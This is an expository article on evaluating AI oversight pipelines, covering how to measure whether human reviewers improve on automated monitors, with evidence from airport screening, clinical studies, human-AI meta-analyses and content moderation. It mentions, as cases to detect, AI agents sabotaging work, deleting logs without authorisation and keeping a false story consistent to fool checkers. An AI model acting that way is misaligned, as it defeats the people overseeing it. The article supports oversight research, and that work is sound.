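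The monitor and the reviewer are both more likely to miss well-disguised harm. Suppose 50 of the harmful transcripts are obvious and 50 are disguised. The monitor catches all of the obvious ones and 30 of the disguised ones, while the reviewer catches 40 of the obvious ones and 10 of the disguised ones. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, they have 46 catches in common, so the estimated total is 80 × 50 / 46, or about 87. That implies both missed 3 transcripts, when they really missed 16. Calculating separately for each kind gives the correct totals of 50 and 50, but the analyst has to know which features make harm hard to see. A third source, such as customer complaints, can reveal some of the dependence between the other two, but harm hidden from all three remains uncounted.

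When the errors are positively related, capture-recapture gives an underestimate. This can serve as a rough lower limit that requires only checking the existing flags, and a random audit can show how far it falls below the true number.

### Planting cases with known answers

A study can also plant cases among the real work, so that the analyst knows the right answer for each one, including those that both the monitor and the reviewer miss. At the catch rates in the queue, the monitor would miss about 40 of 200 planted transcripts, enough to measure the reviewer's catch rate on the monitor's misses to within about 15 percentage points. Finding 40 natural misses would require randomly auditing about 19,000 cleared transcripts.

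Airports have long used threat image projection, in which software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, provided they weren't too easy. The paper recommends at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result affects someone's job. By the standard formula it uses, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 projections and reaching 0.9 about 390. Projections appeared in 2.9% of bags at this airport, so a screener there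 has to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100 projections.

They also compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more projections were also more likely to catch the real items. An earlier study found this relationship in one set of data but not in another, so the new result is important evidence that planted cases measure a relevant skill. This doesn't mean that a screener who catches 80% of projections would catch 80% of real threats.

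Planted cases mislead when they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 projections. After correction for how the images were chosen, 24% had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe's heel. Another common problem was an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but 8% for bags and suitcases, so careful placement can avoid most of them. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons, and may stop looking for real ones.

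Reviewers also learn the testers' habits. The US Transportation Security Administration says in *Covert Testing* that when officers begin to discover its methods consistently, its testers start again with harder ones. An operator could check whether planted transcripts are recognisable by mixing them with real harmful ones and asking reviewers which were planted.

Planting harmful transcripts also changes the work being measured, because it makes harm more common. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to counteract this. If an operator planted harmful transcripts in 2.9% of a queue with a 1% base rate, reviewers would see nearly four times as much harm as usual and might catch a larger share of it. That possible improvement is a good reason to keep planting permanently, but it also makes the results a poor basis for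 estimating what reviewers caught before planting began.

Several proposals would use planted cases in AI oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest putting known errors into an agent's output to see whether users' judgement is declining, and Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many planted flaws get past both monitors and people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking catch rates on planted faults over time and comparing how often reviewers override the machine with how often the machine is known to be wrong. Researchers have also planted dangerous commands among the actions that people approve for coding agents.

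All such tests are limited to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. Similarly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that experiments in which a developer instructs an AI to sabotage its work show what an oversight system can catch under controlled conditions, which isn't quite the same as what it catches in real use. Random audits are less efficient but can find harm that nobody anticipated. An operator who can do both should use planted cases to compare the monitor and reviewer, and audits to check whether the planted cases resemble the harm that occurs in real use.

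### When the reviewer's verdict becomes the truth

For real transcripts, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. If the analyst accepts the reviewer's verdicts in the queue as the right answers, the reviewer is right by definition. The monitor then appears to catch only 50 of 248 harmful transcripts, or 20%, and the 40 harmful transcripts that it caught and the reviewer missed count as false alarms. No monitor can add anything by this measure, because the reviewer's verdict already determines the answer.

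Psychologists call it criterion contamination when the standard of truth includes the judgement it is supposed to test. This also affects monitors that developers train on reviewers' past verdicts. If they score such a monitor against more verdicts of the same kind, it gets the highest score by copying the reviewers, including their mistakes. The same question arises whenever a study scores monitors against human labels, such as those people gave to transcripts for the AI evaluator METR.

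A study can establish the right answer through independent adjudication, in which people other than the reviewer under test decide each case without seeing the reviewer's verdict or the monitor's score. These adjudicators have more time and better evidence, such as server logs or an interview with the user. If they see the score and follow it when in doubt, the monitor will look more accurate than it is and the reviewer will appear to add less.

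The adjudicators also need to treat flagged and cleared cases alike. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive test, and researchers used a different standard for the other 74. If the standard is stricter for positive results than for negative ones, the scan's catch rate will look too high and its false alarm rate too low. The same would happen if investigators spent an hour on each flagged transcript but skimmed the cleared ones, because they would record many of the harmful transcripts the monitor missed as harmless.

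Sometimes later events reveal the right answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of banking fraud, which eventually comes to light, so an operator can score both the reviewer and the monitor against what happened. It also warns against treating reviewers as a fixed source of truth, since a monitor that sends them hundreds of cases a day will tire them and get worse answers. Later outcomes can also mislead. In the ECG study, some patients with undiagnosed disease had no serious event within 30 days, and others had an event for a different reason. Similarly, an agent's sabotage might have no visible effect for months, or none at all because a reviewer stopped it.

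### What agreement between reviewers can show

When no outcome will ever settle a case, researchers often use agreement among several people as a substitute for truth. The alternative annotator test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses it to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. The analyst sets one person aside and counts how often the model agrees with the others at least as well as that person does:

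ρ(model) = share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the excluded person

ρ(person) = share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model

The model counts as beating that person if ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε, where ε is an allowance of 0.1 to 0.2 for the model's lower cost. The analyst repeats this test for every person, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the people.

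On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models available in 2024 passed with some form of instructions. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cases where different people label different items. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs with standard instructions and 47% with the best instructions for each pair.

Passing the test from Calderon and colleagues shows that a model agrees with the group of reviewers about as well as another member would, but not that the group is right or that its members have nothing to add. They prove that, for yes/no labels, the model that does best on the test is one that always gives the majority's answer, so a model loses points if it notices a disguised act of sabotage that every reviewer overlooked.

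The basic version also works badly when harm is rare. Suppose three people like the reviewer in the queue make independent errors. A monitor that never flags anything would pass easily, because it would match the other two people at least as well as the excluded person does on 99.9% of transcripts, while the excluded person would do at least as well as the monitor on 98.0%. Calderon and colleagues propose an adjustment for such unbalanced labels, and Omar and colleagues use a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

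They recommend using their test only when people's agreement is at least 0.2 on this scale. Two reviewers like the one in the queue would agree on 95.6% of transcripts, but they would agree on 95.2% by chance, so they would score only 0.09. Yet a transcript that either reviewer flags is far more likely to be harmful. Low agreement can therefore mean that the reviewers find different harmful transcripts, which is what an operator should want from a second check.

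Reviewers may also disagree because the rules are unclear or because they hold different values. Omar and colleagues distinguish studies that need one answer per item from studies in which the disagreement itself is of interest. For the second kind, they suggest testing a model separately against each group of people. An oversight study can keep every adjudicator's label instead of reducing them to a majority verdict, and use the share who called a transcript harmful as the criterion. A monitor that gives a transcript 0.5 is then correct if the adjudicators split evenly on it.

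### Do people define the right answer?

On some questions, human judgement arguably has to remain the standard even if AI becomes better than people at every factual task, because a value is a human value only if people hold it. If nobody would endorse an AI's action even after careful thought under good conditions, the action is by definition out of line with human values, however confidently a model approves it.

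Critics answer that people are too inconsistent to serve as a standard. People's verdicts change with how a question is framed and what they happen to have read, and careful reflection isn't obviously more authentic than a gut reaction. Critics would rather look for an account of human values that holds up despite the inconsistency. They add that if an AI could predict a committee's decision, it could act on the prediction without convening the committee, and would also have fewer chances to manipulate the members.

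People remain part of the standard even under the prediction argument, since the only way to check the predictions' accuracy is to compare them with what real committees decide. The point about inconsistency is harder to answer. It means a study can't treat one person's verdict on one occasion as the truth about values, and that some cases may have no single right answer.

Even if the argument from definition succeeds, it gives no special authority to a hurried reviewer who clicks "approve". Its supporters accept that people who are rushed or lack the relevant expertise can misjudge what their own values imply. They want to learn those values from deliberation among people with different backgrounds, with AI helping to point out inconsistencies. Many oversight decisions also depend on facts, on which people have no such authority. For example, a reviewer's opinion doesn't affect whether an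 agent deleted the logs or whether anyone had authorised it, though it may affect whether the deletion was acceptable given those facts.

A study can ask adjudicators to record the facts and the value judgement separately. For the value judgement, it can have reviewers decide a sample of cases at normal speed, then give the same cases to a panel with full evidence and time to discuss them. The reviewers can also decide the cases again later under the panel's conditions. If a reviewer reverses their quick verdict, it was probably a mistake by their own standard. If they stand by it and the panel disagrees, the reviewer and the panel may have different values, and counting the disagreement as the reviewer's error assumes that the panel's values are the correct standard.

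## Does adding a human improve the final decision?

A reviewer can know things the monitor doesn't and still make the final decisions worse, by overruling the monitor in the wrong cases. To tell a lack of information from poor use of it, a study needs four arms:

| Arm | How each case is decided |
|---|---|
| Monitor alone | The monitor's score, with a fixed threshold |
| Human alone | A reviewer who never sees the monitor's output |
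| Human with monitor | A reviewer who sees the output and has the final say |
| Statistical combination | A fitted rule that uses the monitor's score and the judgement of a reviewer who hasn't seen it |

An operator mostly wants to know whether the human with the monitor does better than the monitor alone, because that difference is the effect of adding the reviewer. Many experiments instead use the human alone as the baseline. This measures how much the monitor helps the person, which can be a lot even if the person contributes nothing. The statistical combination's gain over the monitor alone measures the reviewer's independent information. If the combination also beats the human with the monitor, the reviewer is wasting information that a formula could use.

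A reviewer who sees the monitor's output can also do better than the statistical combination. The output may point the reviewer to one suspicious command in a long transcript, and the reviewer may then work out something that neither would have found alone. The statistical combination can use only what the reviewer noticed without the monitor's help.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, doctors without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors evidently made poor use of the model. But the trial lacked the fourth arm, which would have combined the unaided doctors' answers with GPT-4's, so it can't show whether those doctors knew anything GPT-4 had missed.

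Researchers can randomise whether people see a tool's output even where the law requires a person to decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, where judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received a risk tool's recommendation in a random subset of bail hearings. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate didn't change. The trial had no arm in which the tool decided alone, so the team calculated a range for how it would have performed, as D'Amour does for the lender. Always following the tool would have produced more errors than the judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who could safely have been released without it.

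### Why the human should judge first

An analyst can measure a reviewer's independent information only if the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the monitor's score. The analyst can still test whether a later judgement adds anything to the score, but the test will miss any information the reviewer discarded after seeing it.

People often give up much of their own judgment when they see an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved their own estimates about halfway towards it on average, and they relied on it more under time pressure. Margondai and colleagues cite a mammography study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. People also admit doubt less often. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026),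 access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%, or from 39% to 7% when money was at stake. An operator who knows that a reviewer is unsure could send the case to someone else.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the standard design for collecting one person's judgements with and without AI advice. The participant makes a prediction, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final decision. However, committing to an answer first can make people less likely to over-rely on AI. If an operator's reviewers normally see the monitor's flag straight away, the study also needs a randomly chosen group that sees it straight away.

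The effect also depends on which parts of the AI's output people see. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had paid raters check AI-written sentences for factual errors, and showed each group different parts of an AI fact-checker's work. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. On the sentences the fact-checker got right, raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were 79.3% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On the sentences it got wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

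These results changed as the raters gained practice. In a later round, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and seeing the fact-checker's verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate than they were with no help. An operator therefore can't assume that a result from new reviewers will still hold a few months later.

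### Errors corrected and errors introduced

When the reviewer has the final say, the reviewer's effect on accuracy is

value = monitor errors corrected − errors introduced

Suppose a monitor is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overrides it 80 times, correcting 30 errors and introducing 50. The final decision is then right in 880 cases, 20 fewer than without the reviewer.

The overrides may still help find the monitor's errors. The monitor is wrong on 10% of all cases, but on 37.5% of those the reviewer overrides. That rate may justify a second look, though it is too low to justify reversing the monitor's decision. If the operator sends the 80 disputed cases to a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the specialist will decide 72 of them correctly. The monitor is right on 850 of the other 920, which brings the total to 922 correct decisions. Sending the specialist 80 random cases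 would not improve accuracy, since the monitor is already right on 90% of those.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the figures to apply this account to ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI correctly disagreed with the person's first judgement in 21% of cases, and people then changed their minds only 34% of the time. It wrongly disagreed in 13% of cases, and people then rejected its advice 80% of the time. These averages imply that people corrected the AI in about 10% of cases and introduced errors in about 14%, making them roughly 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone.

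Berger and colleagues compared this with a simple way of combining independent judgements. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer decides. If all the errors are independent, its accuracy is

p_H × p_AI + p_H² × (1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

p_H is a person's accuracy and p_AI is the AI's. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right.

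The team calculated from recorded judgements that this method would have outperformed people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was correct, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, the method roughly matches the AI alone on average, so most of its advantage over ordinary advice comes from overturning fewer correct AI answers. It needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

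A plain count of corrections treats all errors as equally bad, which can be very misleading when harm is rare. Suppose the reviewer in the invented queue errs independently of the monitor and has the final say on every transcript. The reviewer removes 485 false alarms and adds 10 catches, but also adds 188 false alarms and loses 40 catches. The total number of errors falls, because the reviewer corrects 495 and introduces 228, but the pipeline now catches 50 harmful transcripts instead of 80. The reviewer therefore improves the pipeline only if a missed harm is less bad than about 10 false alarms.

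The value of overrides also varies greatly between people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seemed more likely to use relevant private information. An average over all judges would have hidden this group, so an operator should score each reviewer individually where there are enough cases.

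Some of the best evidence that overrides can carry information comes from a software fault at a child-welfare agency, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, the system showed them some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that the workers were more likely to override the score when it was badly wrong. Their decisions matched the correct score, which they hadn't seen, better than the score they were shown. They were evidently using other information about the families.

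You can't tell much about the value of human reviewers from how often they override a monitor alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't reported and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have worked.

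### The average across experiments

Researchers use the word synergy when a human-AI combination beats both the human alone and the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested for synergy using 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

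The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract their results and update the averages. It covers only generative AI, so its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. In its October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that human-AI combinations again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

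The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 results, from 54 experiments, also measured the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure shrinks to −0.20. The automated extraction seems reliable, though the checks were small. An agent built on another company's model checked the results from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

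Results varied widely in both analyses. In the comparison with the better party, about 98% of the variation in the 2024 analysis and 94% in the 2026 one reflected real differences between results rather than chance in sampling. The average therefore does not reliably predict how any particular combination will perform.

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended strongly on who was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate the difference. They had the same interface and the same AI accuracy:

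| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved human performance more when the AI was stronger than the human.

The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, the average effect of combining humans and AI was negative when people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive when they created content (g = 0.19), though the positive effect was not clearly different from zero. Explanations made no significant difference in that analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more when the AI explained its output, and combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. These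 2026 patterns are exploratory, since the team tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others.

Some human-AI combinations achieve synergy. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and picking the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three quarters right. Most of the teams' gains came when people recognised that their own answer was wrong and switched to a correct AI answer.

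### What the averages mean for oversight

A reviewer and monitor have synergy when they are more accurate together than either is alone, so they can improve on the monitor without having synergy. Suppose the monitor is right on 70% of cases, the reviewer on 80%, and the two together on 78%. The combination improves on the monitor by 8 percentage points but is less accurate than the reviewer alone. If the monitor is the more accurate of the two, any combination that improves on it also has synergy. In that case, the 2024 figure of −0.54 is more relevant than the overall average, and it is a serious warning about letting a weaker reviewer overrule a stronger monitor.

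The averages are also weak evidence of what people know. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results therefore reflect both the value of people's information and the harm from using it badly. The average can be negative even if human judgements would improve a statistical combination, and a positive average may still be well below what an ideal user could have achieved.

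Most of these experiments also differ from an oversight team's work. Half of the videos in the deepfake data were fake, whereas 1% of the transcripts in the invented queue are harmful. In a balanced test, a human-AI combination can improve accuracy by catching more bad cases, but in the queue almost all of the possible improvement comes from removing false alarms. The averages alone therefore can't show whether a reviewer would help catch rare sabotage.

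Xu and colleagues tested tasks closer to oversight, including detecting deception. On items where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points on the items the AI got right and 5.3 points on the items it got wrong, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. Most of the improvement came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right, so they added little that the AI lacked.

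### Checking AI answers with AI help

Reviewers will increasingly have to judge work that is too difficult for them to assess unaided. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, often with help from AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simple versions of this in two studies. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always.

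In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a first answer, discussed each question with a language model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the discussion.

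Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. The model got 192 questions wrong, and participants ended up right on 72 of them. Their overall accuracy implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 questions that the model got right. Participants contributed less than the 72 corrections suggest, because in 20 of them the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants found contradictions in the model's claims or pieced together the answer by questioning it in different ways. These methods may not work on a model that can keep a false story consistent.

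Participants who read arguments for both sides reached 73% accuracy, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%. The other participants reached 69%. The arguments seemed to help most when the model was wrong, although the team hadn't planned that analysis. A promised bonus had no significant effect.

In a more encouraging 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who consulted a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia's team reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants did well by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. If so, the advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

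In Study 2, the researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and gave them much more time, about 20 minutes per question. The freelancers saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to check. This half answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. Participants may have trusted the whole answer more whenever they confirmed any part of it.

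Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, beating all 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and the team hadn't assigned people to it at random, so this is weak evidence. But scores varied much less among people who had seen GPT-4's answers, as one would expect if they were mostly following them.

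Both studies used models from 2023. With a more accurate model, reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil.

The study had no arm that combined independent judgements, but Berger's formula gives a rough estimate of how accurate one might have been. If people researching alone are right 73% of the time, GPT-4 is right 75% of the time and all their errors are independent, having a second person settle disagreements would give an accuracy of about 83%. The true figure would probably be lower, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. The second person would have to research about 38% of the questions.

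## What has content moderation shown about the value of human review?

Content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules, provides evidence from systems in daily use rather than from experiments. Platforms have combined automated monitors with human reviewers for years, but in spring 2020 the pandemic suddenly left them with far fewer reviewers.

### YouTube in the spring of 2020

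YouTube's software normally flags a video and a person decides whether it breaks the rules. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers find that millions of flagged videos each quarter don't break the rules. In March 2020 the company sent many reviewers home and let the software remove videos that no person had checked. The second quarter of 2020 was the first full quarter under this arrangement.

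| | First quarter of 2020 | Second quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The removal figures come from YouTube's enforcement reports, as cited by Tubefilter (2020). The appeal figures come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, which puts first-quarter removals at 5.6 million instead of 6.1 million. YouTube wrote that removals more than doubled, but using the 6.1 million figure, they rose by 87%.

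Even 87% overstates the change, because removals in the first quarter were unusually low. The marketing research company WARC put them about two million videos below normal. YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so removals rose only about 27% over the year.

The appeals are better evidence that accuracy fell. People appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but the share of appeals that succeeded doubled. YouTube accepts that its software was less accurate than its reviewers in some cases. When the company began to bring reviewers back, Tubefilter (2020) quoted YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, as saying that the machines couldn't be as precise as people.

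But YouTube lowered its threshold for automated removal at the same time as it reduced human review. It could have removed only what its few reviewers had time to check, but it deliberately let the software remove more and accepted more mistakes. It accepted the lowest accuracy on violent extremism and child safety, and removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the extra mistakes therefore came from the lower threshold, and YouTube might have made those even with all its reviewers at work.

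The invented queue shows why the totals can't separate the two causes. Suppose the operator removes every transcript that ends up flagged, the monitor's and reviewer's errors are independent, and the monitor's scores follow the two bell curves assumed earlier:

| Arrangement | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags, reviewer confirms | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Monitor alone, same threshold | 80 | 495 | 575 |
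| Monitor alone, lower threshold | 84 | 683 | 767 |
| Monitor alone, threshold raised to allow only 10 wrong removals | 27 | 10 | 37 |

If an operator drops the reviewer and lowers the threshold on the same day, removals rise from 50 to 767. Losing the reviewer accounts for 525 of the extra removals and the new threshold for 192, but the operator can't work out this split from the totals. To isolate the reviewer's value, the analyst compares the first and last rows, which have the same number of wrong removals, and finds that the reviewer adds 13 correct removals.

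YouTube could have made such a comparison that quarter by giving its remaining reviewers a random sample of the videos the software had flagged, along with each video's score. The reviewers' verdicts would have shown how many wrongful removals a human check would have prevented at each score threshold.

### The opposite result at Facebook

Facebook also lost reviewers in the same months, and it removed less of some kinds of content. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) explains that the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. The reviewers' work also helps Facebook's software find identical or nearly identical copies of those posts. Gizmodo reported that Facebook acted on 1.7 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the first quarter and 911,000 in the second.

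The amount of content acted on at Instagram, which Facebook owns, then recovered. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) shows that Instagram acted on 277,400 pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the second quarter and 1.3 million in the third. For child nudity and sexual exploitation, the number rose from 481,000 to 1.0 million.

These counts also depend on how much harmful content people post and on changes to the software. Facebook's count for suicide and self-injury had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and the pandemic affected only the end of that quarter. Still, Facebook's explanation is plausible, and it describes a contribution that YouTube's removals don't show. A reviewer who identifies one harmful image may enable the software to catch thousands of copies. An analyst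 who compares verdicts case by case would credit the software alone with catching those copies.

The effects of a brief absence of reviewers may also understate their value. YouTube trains its software on human verdicts, so in spring 2020 the software still benefited from earlier verdicts.

### What appeals can measure

YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos in the second quarter and rejected about 164,000 appeals. Each figure is about 1.4% of the videos it removed. Nobody appealed the other 97%, so even if every appeal decision was correct, the share of wrongful removals could have been anywhere between 1.4% and 98.6%.

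The true share of mistaken removals was probably well below the 50% success rate of appeals, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 3.2 million of the removed videos were spam, and few spammers would expect to win. But many people with a good case may not have bothered to appeal, since about 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for most videos removed without human review, so their owners had less to lose by letting the removal stand.

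The success rate also changes with how readily people appeal. Google's *Transparency Report* lists 9.5 million removals for a different quarter, in which creators appealed 5.1% of removals and won 15% of those appeals. The success rate was much higher in early 2020, at 25%, but YouTube reinstated about the same share of all removed videos in both periods (0.7% in early 2020 and 0.8% in the other quarter). The figures within a quarter don't quite match, because creators have 30 days to appeal and some decisions fall in the next quarter.

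A senior reviewer who didn't make the original decision judges each YouTube appeal. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the standard is still the judgement of YouTube's own staff. In the same quarter, Facebook received far fewer appeals because it couldn't always offer them, so the fall can't be used to judge its accuracy.

Appeals against removals also can't reveal harmful posts that a platform left online. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reviews both removals and decisions to leave content up. Its staff check whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, but their rulings don't bind the platform. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, they overturned 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 decisions for which they could review the content. They overturned 52% of decisions to remove content, 63%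 of decisions to leave it up and 35% of account suspensions.

The 59% covers only decisions that someone disagreed with strongly enough to dispute, so it doesn't estimate how often platforms are wrong. Some of the people who bring disputes belong to organised groups. In nearly half of the cases reviewed, a user had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. The Centre overturned 70% of those decisions.

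The platforms also influence which cases the Centre can review. In another 7,378 disputes, they didn't supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Including these defaults, the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% of decided disputes, if they were right in every default, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one.

Missing content also changes the mix of cases reviewed. Account suspensions make up 44% of eligible disputes but only about 5% of the cases reviewed, because platforms rarely supply the post that led to the suspension. In disputes over posts left online, the Centre can often follow the link to the post. Weighting the three overturn rates by each type's share of eligible disputes lowers the average from 59% to 49%. This corrects only for the mix of types, since the suspensions the Centre could review may differ from those it couldn't.

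These disputes show that careful human review finds many mistakes among contested decisions, but not whether an ordinary reviewer would have prevented them, because the 59% covers decisions by both software and people, in unknown proportions. An operator could learn much more by giving the same appeal reviewers a random sample of uncontested decisions, without telling them which ones were uncontested.

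### Meta's change in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its content review in the next few years (Meta, 2026). It plans to rely less on outside contractors but to keep people for the most consequential decisions, such as appeals against the loss of an account and reports to the police. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in June that AI already did half of the company's content review. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) describes a plan for AI to do more than 90% of the review for some content formats by the end of the year.

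Meta defends the change with test results. It says its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In earlier tests, its software found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and detected 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. In one case, the software detected a stolen account from a login in a new place, a changed password and an edited profile, each of which alone would have looked harmless to a person.

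*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises interviews in which some employees gave the *Guardian* a very different account. They said that the systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that break no rule. They also said that some teams are down to half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

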